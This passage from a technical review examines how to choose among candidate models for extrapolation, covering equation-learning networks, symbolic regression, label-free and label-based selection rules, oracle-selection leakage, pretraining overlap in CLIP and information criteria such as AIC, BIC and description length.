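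This comparison tests the building blocks as well as the selection rule. The ordinary network has no sine unit, so no selection rule could have found the true formula among such networks. An experiment on a robot arm with three joints gives more direct evidence for the rule. Martius and Lampert plotted the extrapolation error of every network in the pool, and the networks that extrapolated best had both few active units and a low validation error.

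They also tried three harder formulas with four inputs each, training on values between −1 and 1 and testing out to ±2:

- F-1: y = ⅓ [sin(πx₁) + sin(2πx₂ + π/8) + x₂ − x₃x₄]
- F-2: y = ⅓ [sin(πx₁) + x₂ cos(2πx₁ + π/4) + x₃ − x₄²]
- F-3: y = ⅓ [(1 + x₂) sin(πx₁) + x₂x₃x₄]

| Test | EQL, training range | EQL, far range | Ordinary network, far range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 0.010 | 0.016 | 0.364 |
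| F-1 | 0.010 | 0.026 | 0.92 |
| F-2 | 0.01 | 0.026 | 0.49 |
| F-3 | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.40 |
| F-3, no cosine units | 0.01 | 0.011 | – |
| Cart-pendulum | 0.010 | 0.180 | 0.195 |

EQL's error in the training range is about 0.01 in every row, whether or not it extrapolates well.

On F-3, EQL missed the true formula in nine of ten runs. It replaced the sine with a term of the form x₁ cos(βx₁), which has a similar shape near zero but swings more widely as x₁ grows. When Martius and Lampert removed the cosine units, EQL always found the right formula. They knew the formula in advance, but someone who didn't could also have found it by training with several sets of units. The correct formula has fewer active units than the approximation and the same validation error, so either rule would select it.

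F-2 looks like a success, but the formula is wrong. The true equation multiplies x₂ by a cosine, which takes two hidden layers and at least six active units. The chosen network had one hidden layer and five active units, and imitated the product by adding two waves whose phases depend on x₂. Such imitations are possible because

cos(u − v) − cos(u + v) = 2 sin(u) sin(v)

and sin(v) is close to v when v is small. With v = 0.41x₂, where 0.41 is the coefficient in the network's formula, sin(v) is 11 percent below v at x₂ = 2 and 39 percent below it at x₂ = 4. An approximation like this can therefore pass a test that stops at 2 and fail further out. Since it has fewer units than the true formula, a preference for simplicity works against the truth here.

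Later studies also found wrong formulas that predicted accurately. Jacobson, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable neural equation learning for high-dimensional materials data*, tested a descendant of EQL on 31 known physics equations. All 31 chosen formulas had an R² above 0.99 on test data, where 1 means perfect predictions and 0 means no better than always predicting the average. Only 19 had exactly the right structure. Some of the mismatches were minor, such as a formula that contained both true terms plus extra ones that contributed almost nothing to the prediction. In a more extreme case from *The Dynamics of Discoverability* (2026), a program called SINDy reached an R² of 1.00 on held-out data with an equation that contained none of the true terms.

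The cart-pendulum is a pendulum attached to a cart on a rail. Two of its four equations divide by sin²(x₂) + 1, and the 2016 version of EQL has no division. According to *ERBench* (2026), networks of this type can be expected to recover only formulas that their architecture covers. On points just outside the training range, EQL did worse than the ordinary network, with an error of 0.062 against 0.018. Both did poorly further out. The poor extrapolation did not show up in the validation error, because EQL fitted the training range down to the noise even without division.

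Sahoo and colleagues added division units to the last layer and inserted rounds of training on unlabelled inputs from the whole expected test range, including the part outside the training data. These rounds penalise denominators that are negative or close to zero and outputs larger than a preset bound. Using the method therefore requires knowing roughly where the target inputs lie and how large the outputs can be. Kubalík, Derner and Babuška (2023) object in *Toward Physically Plausible Data-Driven Models* that one cannot in general estimate such a bound reliably in advance.

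With the new network and the scaled rule, the median error over ten runs was 0.01 on both F-2 and F-3. On F-4, a harder formula that nests a sine inside a cosine, the median was 0.23, and single runs ranged from 0.07 to 1.04. The original EQL with the rank rule had medians of 0.03 on F-2, 0.35 on F-3 and 0.37 on F-4. Most of the gain on F-3 must come from better training, because the 2016 networks rarely found the true formula, and no rule could have chosen it when they hadn't.

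Sahoo and colleagues also generated eight random formulas, to avoid the bias of picking examples by hand. Selecting models without target labels gave median errors of 0.01, 0.01, 0.03, 0.08, 0.14, 0.27, 0.51 and 0.76. The last is worse than the 0.50 that always predicting zero would have given on that formula. Single runs could be far worse, with an error of 4.65 on the formula whose median was 0.08. Ordinary networks did worse on all eight, with medians between 0.99 and 2.03. The random formulas came from EQL's own architecture, so the network could always express the true equation, which might not be true of real problems.

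### Weights chosen by an expert

Counting active units treats a cosine as no more complex than an addition. An engineer who models engines may consider a cosine much less plausible. Werner and colleagues therefore let an expert set a cost c for each type of unit. The complexity of a formula is the number of active weights belonging to each type, multiplied by that type's cost and added up:

complexity = Σ c_u × (active weights of type u)

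For two problems with motors, experts set these costs:

| Operation | Cost |
|---|---|
| Addition, subtraction | 1 |
| Multiplication, squaring | 2 |
| Square root | 3 |
| Division, logarithm, exponential | 5 |
| Cosine | 10 |

The costs enter the penalty during training, which changes the formulas in the pool, and they replace the plain count in the scaled selection rule. An expert can also forbid combinations, such as a cosine of a cosine.

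Werner and colleagues tested the effect on data from y = 8 cos(0.5x) − 4, with x between −1 and 1 and noise of 0.01. One parabola stays within 0.003 of the curve in that range, but at x = 4 it gives −11.7, while the true value is −7.3. They tried 19 penalty settings, with the penalty for a cosine ranging from a tenth to ten times the penalty for squaring, and trained 78 candidates for each. The rule chose cosines when they had the lower penalty and polynomials when squaring did. With equal penalties it mostly chose polynomials, because training converged better with squaring units.

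In this example, the expert's opinion decides the outcome, and it can be wrong. The motor penalties are five times as large for a cosine as for a square, which would favour the parabola. The data contain some evidence for the cosine, since on 1,000 fresh points the true curve would have lower squared error than the best parabola more than 99 percent of the time. But the parabola's root-mean-square error is only about 1 percent higher, and the scaled rule gives such a small difference almost no weight if the pool also contains poor fits.

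Kubalík and colleagues point out that this kind of expert knowledge can be hard to specify reliably, since even complicated nested formulas are sometimes useful. They instead use facts about the system's behaviour as constraints. For example, a wheeled robot's position must not change when both speed commands are zero. Researchers can check this on made-up inputs without measuring anything. Among models whose validation error is within a tolerance, Kubalík and colleagues choose the one with the fewest active weights and units. When models are equally complex, they accept a new one only if it is no worse on validation error or on any of the constraints.

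### Formulas never found and formulas passed over

A bad result can mean that the pool contained no good formula or that the selection rule failed to choose it. Regret measures only the second kind of failure, because it compares the chosen model with the best one in the pool. The failures on F-3 and the cart-pendulum were mainly of the first kind. A better rule would not have helped in the nine runs that missed F-3, and EQL could not express the cart-pendulum's equation. Both kinds occurred on the random formulas of Sahoo and colleagues, since selection with a few labelled target points did much better on some of them.

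Desmond (2025), in *(Exhaustive) Symbolic Regression and model selection by minimum description length*, describes a simple case of failed search. The data were 100,000 noise-free points from the bell curve of the standard normal distribution. A program that tries every formula up to a certain length found the curve's formula in its shortest form, with seven symbols. Of five other leading programs, only Operon found it, in a longer form with eleven symbols. The other four returned approximations, so no selection rule could have recovered the true formula from their results. But exhaustive search is practical only for short formulas. Searching up to ten symbols takes about 200 hours of processor time, and that time grows exponentially with formula length.

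In a larger test, reported in *Know When the Equation Is Wrong* (Cham, Tama and Wang, 2026), most of the misses also occurred because the search didn't find the true equation. A language model proposed about 800 to 1,000 formulas per problem, and the program kept the 24 with the best balance of fit and simplicity. Across six versions of the method, the top-ranked formula matched the true function on only 8 to 13 of about 104 problems. In each version, the best match ranked second or third on at most two more problems, and fourth to tenth on at most one more. The program may have discarded some correct formulas before the final ranking, but there is little sign that it often ranked a correct formula just below a wrong one. The proposals came from Llama-3.1-8B, a small language model from 2024. A stronger model might find more of the true equations, which would make selection matter more.

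Selection can still make a large difference when the search misses the true equation. Fall and Gaba generated 50 noisy points from a quadratic function with x between −2 and 2 and tested on x from 3 to 5. They used PySR, a program that evolves formulas and returns a *Pareto front*, the candidates that no other candidate beats on both error and complexity. The front contained no polynomial. PySR's default rule chose an exponential with an R² of −43.1 on the test range, while a product of a sine and a linear term on the same front had an R² of 0.48. The product also fitted the training data better, with an R² of 0.98 against 0.82, so choosing by training error alone would have favoured it over the exponential. The default rule gave too much weight to the exponential's shorter formula.

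In a benchmark that Fall and Gaba built to include such cases, 22 of 100 runs had both a very bad candidate (R² below −10) and a good one (above 0.5) on the same front. Under a looser definition, 57 runs had such a pair, and the default rule chose the bad candidate in 24 of them. In those 24 runs, a better rule could have chosen a much better candidate without further search.

### Data without a known compact law

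Martius and Lampert used EQL to predict the energy of one type of X-ray that atoms emit from the atomic number Z. The energy is roughly proportional to Z² (Moseley's law), but interactions among the electrons add corrections that no closed formula captures. They trained on elements up to number 91 and tested on numbers 92 to 100. The combined rule selected a formula with only the Z² law, so they chose by validation error alone. EQL then did about as well as support vector regression, a standard method that does not produce formulas, and significantly better than an ordinary network. They dropped simplicity because they knew the physics, and the rule provides no way to tell when this is appropriate.

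Werner and colleagues applied the scaled rule to two industrial problems. The first was predicting the power loss in an electric machine, where they trained on about 80 percent of the operating range and tested on all of it. The losses go up to 4,558 watts, and the chosen formulas had a median error of 0.02 to 0.03 watts. All five runs found the same quadratic formula with six parameters, which used only two of the four inputs. The simplicity rule worked well here, evidently because these data follow a simple law.

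The second problem was the torque of a combustion engine, for which nobody knows a compact law. The rule chose formulas with a median of 65 parameters and an error of 2.48 newton-metres. Choosing by validation error alone gave formulas with 448 parameters and an error of 1.44. When the rule used the experts' costs, it chose formulas with 32 parameters, and the error rose to 3.17. The test points came from the same range as the training data, so these errors show how much accuracy the simpler formulas lose in interpolation. The experiment did not test whether the longer formulas would also be better at engine speeds or loads beyond that range.

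Without a known equation, it can also be unclear what form the right answer should take. Jacobson and colleagues used 96 simulated boundaries between copper crystals to search for a formula linking a boundary's energy to the angle between the crystals. Known theory covers only small angles. Separate runs of PySR produced formulas with different combinations of roots, logarithms and trigonometric functions, and their R² values on held-out data ranged from about 0.60 to 0.93. Jacobson and colleagues treat such formulas as hypotheses to test with further simulations or experiments.

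Another option is to keep several formulas instead of choosing one. *Discovering Causal Relations and Equations from Data* (2023) describes a method that weights each formula by its validation error and complexity and combines their predictions. Outside the training range, the predictions separate into groups, which shows how uncertain the extrapolation is. Cham and colleagues used disagreement among formulas to set the width of prediction intervals designed to contain the true value 90 percent of the time. In the best version of their method, intervals that widened where the formulas disagreed reached or came close to that rate outside the training range on 100 of 109 problems, compared with 58 for intervals of fixed width.

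## What a few labelled target points change

Sahoo and colleagues also tested a rule that uses some labelled data from the target regime. They generated 40 points outside the training range, with the correct outputs, and used them to choose among trained networks but not to train any. If ṽ_int is the scaled validation error in the training range and ṽ_ex is the scaled error on the 40 points, the rule picks the network with the smallest

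0.5 ṽ_int² + 0.5 ṽ_ex²

The table compares this rule with the label-free one on the eight random formulas from the previous section. The label-free rule combines validation error with the number of active units. The first digit in each formula's name is the number of hidden layers in the network that generated it. The figures are median errors in the target range over ten runs.

| Formula | EQL, no target labels | EQL, 40 target labels | Ordinary network, 40 target labels |
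|---|---|---|---|
| RE2-1 | 0.27 | 0.02 | 1.54 |
| RE2-2 | 0.14 | 0.04 | 1.04 |
| RE2-3 | 0.76 | 0.52 | 0.90 |
| RE2-4 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.95 |
| RE3-1 | 0.51 | 0.46 | 1.04 |
| RE3-2 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 1.85 |
| RE3-3 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.52 |
| RE3-4 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 1.64 |

The labels lowered EQL's median error on five formulas and left it unchanged on three. They also prevented some very bad choices, reducing the worst run's error from 4.65 to 0.06 on RE3-2 and from 1.64 to 0.52 on RE3-4. On RE2-2, all ten runs without labels had an error of 0.14, so the label-free rule may have selected the same wrong formula every time.

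Labels cannot yield a good model if the pool doesn't contain one. Sahoo and colleagues report that they could not learn RE2-3 and RE3-1 with satisfactory precision, and even with labels the error on RE2-3 was slightly higher than the 0.50 from always predicting zero. Labels also did not make the ordinary networks accurate, as these could not express the true formulas. Support vector regression had errors above 11 on five of the eight formulas when selected by validation error alone. With the 40 labels, its errors ranged from 0.37 to 1.81, which is much better but still poor.

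The labels made a large difference for Eureqa, a program that evolves formulas. On F-4, the hardest of the hand-written formulas, its median error fell from 0.85 to 0.18. On the cart-pendulum, the version of EQL with division units had a median error of 0.06 when selected with labels, but one of the ten runs reached 4.20, compared with 0.96 for always predicting zero. Sahoo and colleagues think that enlarging the pool by trying more penalty strengths would make such failures less common.

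### Why simplicity stopped helping

The rule with labels ignores the number of active units because a search over the three possible weights showed that counting them made the choices worse. Sahoo and colleagues suspect that the number of units is a misleading measure of simplicity, since a network can express the right function through a trigonometric identity with more terms. For example, sin(x + π/8) needs one sine unit, while 0.92 sin(x) + 0.38 cos(x) needs two but is the same function apart from rounding. If training finds only the longer version, a preference for few units may reject it in favour of a shorter formula that is wrong. Both versions have almost the same error on the target points, so selecting by that error doesn't penalise the longer one.

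Without target labels, simplicity substitutes for information about the target regime, so it unsurprisingly matters less once labels provide that information. However, the weights came from a search over all the datasets in the study, so the result shows only that simplicity didn't help for these equations with 40 labels. It might still help with three or four.

### Why 40 points were enough

Forty points were enough to find the right network among more than a hundred candidates, according to Sahoo and colleagues, because wrong formulas have much larger errors than correct ones in the target range. A general guarantee would require many more. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far an average of independent values in a fixed range is likely to be from its expected value. For losses between 0 and 1, M candidates and n random target points, every candidate's average loss is within

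√[ln(2M/δ) / (2n)]

of its true value with probability at least 1 − δ. With 100 candidates, 40 points and 95 percent confidence, this is √(8.29/80), or ±0.32. The chosen candidate could therefore be up to 0.64 worse than the best one, which is almost no guarantee on a scale from 0 to 1. Narrowing the margin to ±0.05 would take about 1,660 points.

Hoeffding's inequality covers even the case where all the candidates are mediocre and differ only slightly. Suppose instead that the pool contains the true formula and that measurements have noise of 0.01. The true formula will almost never differ from a measurement by more than 0.05, but a formula that is wrong by more than 0.1 on a fifth of the target range will do so at nearly every point in that fifth. The chance that 40 random points all fall outside that fifth is 0.8⁴⁰, or about 0.00013. With a hundred such wrong formulas, the chance that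 at least one goes undetected is at most about 1.3 percent.

This argument fails if no candidate is correct, because the choice then depends on comparing averages again. It also applies only to the region where the points lie. For example, the approximate formula for F-2 in the previous section was reasonably accurate out to 2 but much less accurate at 4, so labels between 1 and 2 might not have shown that it was wrong.

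As with the label-free rule, a failed run in the pool can distort the scaling, which may undo the benefit of the labels. Suppose the right formula has a validation error of 0.0101 and a target error of 0.02, and a wrong one has 0.0100 and 0.27. If the pool also contains a failed run with a validation error of 0.05 and a target error of 1,000, then after scaling to between 0 and 1, the two formulas differ by only 0.00025 in target error but by 0.0025 in validation error. The rule then picks the wrong formula, even though its unscaled target error is more than 13 times that of the right one.

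### Selection with constraints instead of labels

Kubalík and colleagues object that if a selection rule uses labelled points from the target regime, that regime is "no longer truly unseen". They add that such a rule has limited practical use when nobody can take measurements there. They say several earlier studies rely on such labels, including the one by Sahoo and colleagues, but that study tested rules both with and without them. Werner and colleagues also used both, selecting with 40 labelled target points on eleven known equations and with none on the motor and engine data. Their networks recovered seven of the eleven equations in every run, but this success with labels does not show how often the label-free rule would find the right formula for an engine.

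Kubalík and colleagues use known properties of the system, instead of labels, as constraints in both training and selection. Their program, N4SR, trains a network similar to EQL, with a penalty in the loss for violating the constraints. To check that a curve falls, for instance, it computes the model's output at three points 0.001 apart and adds up any rises between neighbours. It also keeps adjusting the weight of each penalty so that none dominates the training error.

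Every training step produces a new candidate model. The selection rule from the previous section prefers the simplest model and breaks ties using validation error and the constraints. To test this rule, Kubalík and colleagues ran a second version that broke ties using the error on labelled target points instead. Both versions used the constraints in training. A third version selected with labels but used no constraints.

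The table gives the median errors. Except for the robot, these combine errors in the training and target ranges. The p-values compare the first two versions.

| Problem | Selected with constraints | Selected with labels | p-value | Selected with labels, trained without constraints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TurtleBot (wheeled robot) | 1.43 | 1.23 | 0.67 | 5.52 |
| Force of a magnet | 0.0437 | 0.0438 | 0.48 | 0.112 |
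| Two resistors, 500 samples | 0.047 | 0.069 | 0.64 | 0.502 |
| Two resistors, 10 samples | 0.927 | 0.948 | 0.79 | 1.850 |
| Tyre force when braking | 0.0062 | 0.0053 | 0.52 | 0.0106 |

On most of these problems, using the constraints in training mattered much more than whether constraints or labels were used to select the model. Kubalík and colleagues conclude that the two selection rules perform comparably. None of the differences between the rules is statistically significant, but that does not show that they are equally good.

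If one rule beat the other in 60 percent of random pairings, the rank test used here, with 50 runs of each version, would miss the difference more often than not. The magnet and tyre problems give even less evidence because most runs collapsed to a constant. Only 16 of the 50 magnet runs of one version and 19 of the other produced a usable model, and the published medians evidently leave out the rest. With so few runs, one rule would have to win about 70 percent of the pairings for the difference to be significant. Showing that the rules are equivalent would require deciding in advance how large a difference matters and then ruling out anything larger.

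On the magnet problem, almost all of the combined error comes from noisy measurements in the training range, and the target range contributes less than 1 percent of the squared error. The combined error therefore obscures how much better labels did in the target range, where the median error was 0.0014 with labels and 0.0053 with constraints. On the resistors with 500 samples, constraints did better in the target range, with an error of 0.056 against 0.076 with labels.

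Some of these problems are also weak tests of extrapolation. The robot's test drives started from the same position as the training drive and used the same range of commands. In the tyre problem, the "extrapolation" range is a gap between two densely measured regions, and the training data include ten points inside it.

### When a constraint acts as a label

The resistor problem asks for the resistance of two resistors in parallel, r₁r₂/(r₁ + r₂). The training values go up to 20 ohms and the target values from 20 to 40. One of the constraints is that two equal resistors have half the resistance of one:

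f(r, r) = r/2

One constraint from circuit theory is that two equal resistors in parallel have half the resistance of either one, which gives the exact answer at every point where r₁ = r₂. For example, f(30, 30) = 15 is a noise-free labelled point in the target range, even though it comes from theory instead of a measurement. The other two constraints are that swapping the resistors doesn't change the result and that the result never exceeds either input.

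These constraints still don't fully determine the formula when r₁ and r₂ differ. The formula (r₁ + r₂)/4 satisfies all three throughout the target range, but it gives 15 ohms for resistors of 20 and 40 ohms, where the true value is 13.3. The training data would rule out this formula, since it is badly wrong for 1 and 10 ohms, but they could not rule out one that is accurate up to 20 ohms and behaves like this one above that.

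In the magnet problem, the constraints fix the force at both outer ends of the target range and require the force to change in only one direction between each end and the training range. The true curve there must therefore lie between a measured value and a supplied value, which makes the problem closer to interpolation.

The objection to labels therefore applies to some constraints too, since both can supply information about the target regime. They differ in how one obtains it. An engineer who knows circuit theory already has the resistor constraint, but might need expensive equipment to measure a system in a new operating range. Using that knowledge is legitimate, but success with it does not show that the method would work on a less well understood system.

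### Tuning and oracle selection

Target labels can also influence a choice without appearing in the selection rule. For example, Sahoo and colleagues tuned the two weights in their label-free rule on known equations. The choice then depends much less on the labels than if they had used labels to choose every network, because the same two weights are used for all the equations. The labels would have more influence if a researcher tried dozens of rules on the same test problems and published only the best.

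Published comparisons of methods have a similar problem when some researchers use oracle selection. In *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) measure the effect of oracle selection on image classifiers trained on several domains and tested on others. They call this effect "leakage" and define it as the test accuracy of the settings chosen with test labels minus that of the settings chosen by source validation. In this report's terms, leakage is the regret of source validation over the settings they tried.

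They used DomainNet, which has six domains that differ in picture style, and NICO++, which has six that differ in background or conditions, such as grass or dim light. They trained on three domains and tested on the other three, then swapped the two groups. Leakage was 0.82 and 0.07 percentage points on DomainNet and 1.26 and 0.49 on NICO++. These effects are small, but so are many differences between methods. In the older ranking of ten methods that Yu and colleagues reproduce, second and sixth place are 1.3 points apart. If one research group used oracle selection and another didn't, that alone could change the order.

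Yu and colleagues recommend testing each model on several domains, because settings that suit one may not suit another. Leakage fell by 35 to 79 percent when the same settings had to be used for three test domains. They also note that leakage can occur even when a benchmark prescribes source validation, because researchers can narrow the range of settings after seeing test results.

### Early stopping with the true answers

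A similar issue arises in experiments on whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), a small language model labels examples, some wrongly, and a larger model trains on those labels. The small model stands in for people who may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Those people could not provide the correct answers, which are the unavailable labels here.

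The measure of success is the share of the performance gap that the strong model recovers:

(student accuracy − weak accuracy) / (ceiling accuracy − weak accuracy)

The ceiling is the accuracy the strong model reaches when trained on correct labels. If the weak model scores 60 percent, the student scores 70 and the ceiling is 80, the student has recovered half the gap between the weak model and the ceiling.

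A student often improves at first and then gets worse as it starts to copy the weak model's mistakes. Early stopping means keeping a version from before the end of training, so the saved versions are the candidates. On language tasks, using the correct labels to choose a version recovered 15 percentage points more of the gap than keeping the final version, and 10 points more than using the weak model's labels to choose. On the task of predicting which chatbot answers people prefer, the gain over the final version was about 5 points.

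The paper calls this "cheating" and not a valid method, because the correct labels would be missing in the situation of interest. The results show how much a better stopping rule could gain, but they do not provide one. Adding a loss term that lets the student confidently disagree with its supervisor reduced the problem. For large differences in model size, it cut the advantage of stopping with correct labels from 15 points to about 5.

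*From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) proves for a simplified network that, when data are plentiful, there is a stopping time at which the student fits every correctly labelled training example. Someone with real data would still need a way to find that time without the correct answers. In *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (2025), Shi, Cheng and colleagues improve the training data instead. They point out that just removing examples with wrong labels can leave a poorer set of questions, which makes the student worse on hard ones. Their two-stage method improves both labels and questions, and with some models it recovered the whole gap on mathematical problems.

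### Pretraining on the "unseen" domain

A model may have been trained on data from the target regime before the experiment begins. CLIP, which matches images with text, was trained on a huge collection of pictures from the web. It does well on sketches and paintings, on which models trained mostly on photographs often fail. The web also contains many sketches and paintings, so this result may be weaker evidence that CLIP generalises to new domains than researchers often assumed.

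Mayilvahanan and colleagues first tested a narrower explanation in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023). They removed training images that closely resembled the test images, and accuracy hardly fell. But the training set still contained other images of the same kind, such as sketches of different objects. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) estimates that at least 6.4 percent of the reduced training set, or more than ten million images, were still renditions, its term for images such as sketches, paintings and clip art.

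For the later study, they labelled 19,000 web images by hand and used most of them to train and test classifiers that separate photographs from renditions. They then trained CLIP from scratch on 57 million images that the classifiers had identified as natural, and compared it with versions trained on the same number of images, some of them renditions. They also removed misplaced images from the test sets.

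| Training images (57 million) | Accuracy on natural images | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Natural images only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| 16 million replaced by renditions | 38.6% | 42.1% |
| Random sample from the web | 37.0% | 39.6% |

Without renditions in training, accuracy on them fell by more than half, while accuracy on natural images stayed about the same. The relative loss was similar for training sets from 4 million to 57 million images. Mayilvahanan and colleagues expect the loss to persist at larger scales but had too few renditions to test this.

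Training images from the target domain can help even if they show other types of object. *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* (2025) reports that accuracy can fall considerably less in a test domain if training includes a wide range of other object classes from that domain, along with many other domains. So if a model has to recognise dogs in sketches, removing only the dog sketches from its training data would not make sketches an unseen domain.

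Labels used in pretraining can have a similar effect. Yu and colleagues took a network pretrained on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs. They compared training only its last layer with training the whole network on OfficeHome, a set of pictures of everyday objects in four styles. Training only the last layer gave an average accuracy of 67.9 percent in new domains, against 65.5 percent for the whole network. The network's accuracy there therefore seems to have come mainly from ImageNet. When pretraining used images without labels, training the whole network gave 57.3 percent, against 43.4 percent for the last layer alone.

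This evidence is suggestive but not conclusive. Yu and colleagues mention that training a whole network can also damage useful features from pretraining, which might explain part of the first result. The last-layer method usually did best in the domains that most resembled ImageNet, which supports their view. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* raises the same concern about language models, which have probably seen questions like those in its tests. In one check, students that had learned from images without class labels still did much better than the older image classifier that supervised them.

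Whether such pretraining is a problem depends on the purpose. Someone who needs to classify sketches should prefer a model pretrained on many sketches. But that model's accuracy on sketches is weak evidence of how accurate it would be on thermal images if its training data contained none. A test meant to predict performance in a new domain should therefore use a domain that is also missing from the pretraining data, which is hard to verify when the developer does not publish those data.

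### Using target labels openly

Labels from the target regime are usually worth using if they are available. A report of the results should state how many there were, where they came from and whether they affected training, selection or the design of the rule. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, for example, discloses that the researchers checked their methods against correct answers many times during development, and that they held out both GPT-4, their largest model, and about half of the language tasks throughout the project.

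The labels used to choose a model should not also be used to estimate its error. Suppose 100 classifiers all have a true error rate of 30 percent, and we choose the one with the lowest error on 40 labelled examples. If their mistakes are independent, the chosen classifier's measured error will average about 12 percent, by luck alone. Real classifiers tend to make the same mistakes, which reduces this effect but rarely removes it. A second set of labelled examples, drawn at random from the target regime, avoids the problem.

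Testing how a model performs in an unseen range requires test points from beyond those used for selection. For example, one could train on inputs from −1 to 1, select with labels out to 1.5 and test from 1.5 to 2. In a similar robot experiment, Sahoo and colleagues trained EQL on random movements of a pendulum hanging from a cart, then selected a network using one further trial with stronger random pushes. They used the selected model to help swing the pendulum up and balance it, far outside the training data. This worked in most cases after only two 20-second trials, one for training and one for selection. With an ordinary network, the pendulum swung around but never came close to balancing.

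When labels are expensive, there is little point in paying for a diagnosis of a scan on which all candidates agree. CODA, the method from Kay and colleagues that requests one label at a time, starts by treating the candidates' combined vote as a provisional answer for every input. It uses these answers to estimate how often each candidate predicts each class when a particular class is correct. From those estimates, it calculates the probability that each candidate is the best in the pool.

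CODA then calculates, for every unlabelled input x, how much a label would reduce the uncertainty about which model is best:

gain(x) = H(P) − Σ_c π(c | x) H(P_c)

Here P is the current set of probabilities that each model is best, and H is its entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is zero when one model is certainly the best. P_c is what those probabilities would become if the label were c, and π(c | x) is the estimated probability of that label. The expert labels the input whose gain is largest, CODA updates its estimates, and the process repeats.

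Kay and colleagues tested CODA on 26 tasks with more than 3,500 models in total. It needed fewer than 25 labels to find a model within one percentage point of the best in over half of the cases, and fewer than 100 in over 80 percent. CODA's regret, summed over the first 100 labels, was lower than that of random labelling and four other methods on 18 of the tasks.

CODA's results were less consistent on the four tasks from WILDS, the collection of real-world shifts that includes the hospital and wildlife images. Kay and colleagues picked these tasks because source validation chose a model more than one point worse than the best. CODA did better than random labelling on the wildlife and satellite images but worse on the tumour images and a set of online comments. On CoLA, a test of whether sentences are grammatical, its total regret was six times that of random labelling.

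Kay and colleagues traced the failures on the comments and on CoLA to very uneven class sizes combined with biased models. The best model for the comments was right on 98 percent of the common class but only 54 percent of the rare one. CODA's initial estimate of the class sizes was too balanced, so it underrated this model. On CoLA, CODA eventually chose a model that gave the same answer for every sentence. Labelling some inputs at random first would give a rough idea of the class sizes and might reveal this problem early.

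CODA selects the best model for a fixed collection of inputs, and the benchmark measures regret on that same collection. This suits a biologist with a backlog of photographs to classify. A hospital that will receive new patients needs the collection to represent those patients too. The hospital also needs labels for some randomly chosen cases to estimate the error rate, because the cases CODA picks for labelling are not a representative sample.

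## Tests of simplicity criteria on candidate formulas

*Symbolic regression* searches for the form of a formula as well as its constants. EQL does this with a neural network, but most programs evolve their formulas. As Desmond describes it, such a program starts with random formulas, discards those that fit badly, and makes new ones by changing part of a formula or swapping parts between two. It stores each formula as a tree in which every operator, variable and constant is a node, and complexity is usually the number of nodes. For example, cos(x) has two nodes, and θ₀ + θ₁x² has six if squaring counts as one operator.

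The program returns a Pareto front of formulas, in which longer formulas fit the training data better. The front does not show how much extra accuracy justifies an extra node, so choosing one formula requires a further rule. Desmond adds that the front changes with the definition of complexity, which is largely arbitrary.

### AIC, BIC and description length

Three criteria from statistics combine fit and complexity into one number, and the formula with the lowest number wins. They all use the likelihood L, the probability density that a formula with its best-fitting constants gives to the training data. If the noise is normal with a known standard deviation σ, then −2 log L is the sum of squared errors divided by σ², plus a constant that is the same for every formula. (All logarithms here are natural.) For p fitted constants and n data points, the Akaike and Bayesian information criteria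 are

AIC = −2 log L + 2p

BIC = −2 log L + p log n

At n = 100, each constant adds 2 to AIC and log 100, or about 4.6, to BIC. AIC's penalty corrects for the fact that a formula fits the data used to set its constants better than it fits new data of the same kind. BIC's penalty comes from approximating the probability of the data under the formula, averaged over possible values of the constants. AICc, a version of AIC corrected for small samples, adds a further 2p(p + 1)/(n − p − 1) for a formula with p constants. At n = 100 this is 0.6 for five constants and 10.6 for twenty.

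Neither AIC nor BIC counts operators, so a sine inside a sine inside a sine costs no more than x. Minimum description length does count them:

DL = −log L + k log s + Σ log c_j + Σ (log|θ_i| + ½ log I_ii − ½ log 3)

This is the length of a message that would let someone reconstruct the data using the formula, measured in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits).

- −log L is the cost of sending the data's deviations from the formula.
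- k log s is the cost of the formula's structure, because k nodes filled from s distinct symbols allow sᵏ arrangements.
- Σ log c_j covers any whole numbers that appear when the program simplifies the formula.
- The last sum covers the fitted constants θ_i. I_ii measures how quickly the fit worsens as θ_i moves away from its best value, so 1/√I_ii is roughly the constant's standard error. A constant known to within 1 percent costs 4.1 nats, and one known to within 10 percent costs 1.8, because it needs fewer digits.

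The cosine from the first section shows how the criteria can differ. Suppose we have 100 points spread evenly over [−1, 1], with noise of 0.01. The table gives each criterion's average value for three candidates, without the shared constant. The description length is doubled to put it on the same scale as the other criteria.

| Candidate | Fitted constants | AIC | BIC | 2 × DL | Prediction at x = 3 |
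|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cos(x) | 0 | 100 | 100 | 103 | −0.99 |
| θ₀ + θ₁x² + θ₂x⁴ | 3 | 103 | 111 | 159 | −0.27 |
| θ₀ + θ₁x² | 2 | 111 | 116 | 149 | −3.19 |

The cosine scores best on all three criteria. If the program cannot use cosine, the quartic scores best on AIC and BIC, while the parabola, which has five fewer nodes and one fewer constant, scores best on description length. The parabola is wrong by 2.2 at x = 3 and the quartic by 0.7. With 300 points, the quartic would also score best on description length, because the term for poor fit grows in proportion to n and the penalties grow at most with log n. None of the criteria includes a term for a formula's behaviour at x = 3.

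### The PySR score

PySR, the evolutionary program from earlier sections, uses a simpler heuristic. Each formula's score compares it with the next simpler one on the front:

score = −(change in log loss) / (change in complexity)

If two extra nodes reduce the loss from 0.08 to 0.02, the score is log(4)/2, or 0.69. If one more node reduces it only to 0.018, the score is 0.11. The rule therefore selects the point where the loss drops most steeply. It doesn't depend on the number of data points or the noise level, and Desmond compares it to making up a trade-off between fit and number of constants without knowing the Bayesian theory.

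PySR's *API Reference* lists three ways to choose a formula. "Accuracy" takes the one with the lowest loss, and "score" takes the one with the highest score, which accounts for simplicity. The default, "best", first removes formulas whose loss is more than 1.5 times the lowest on the front, then takes the highest-scoring formula that remains. *Angular Coefficients from Interpretable Machine Learning with Symbolic Regression* (2025) describes the same rule.

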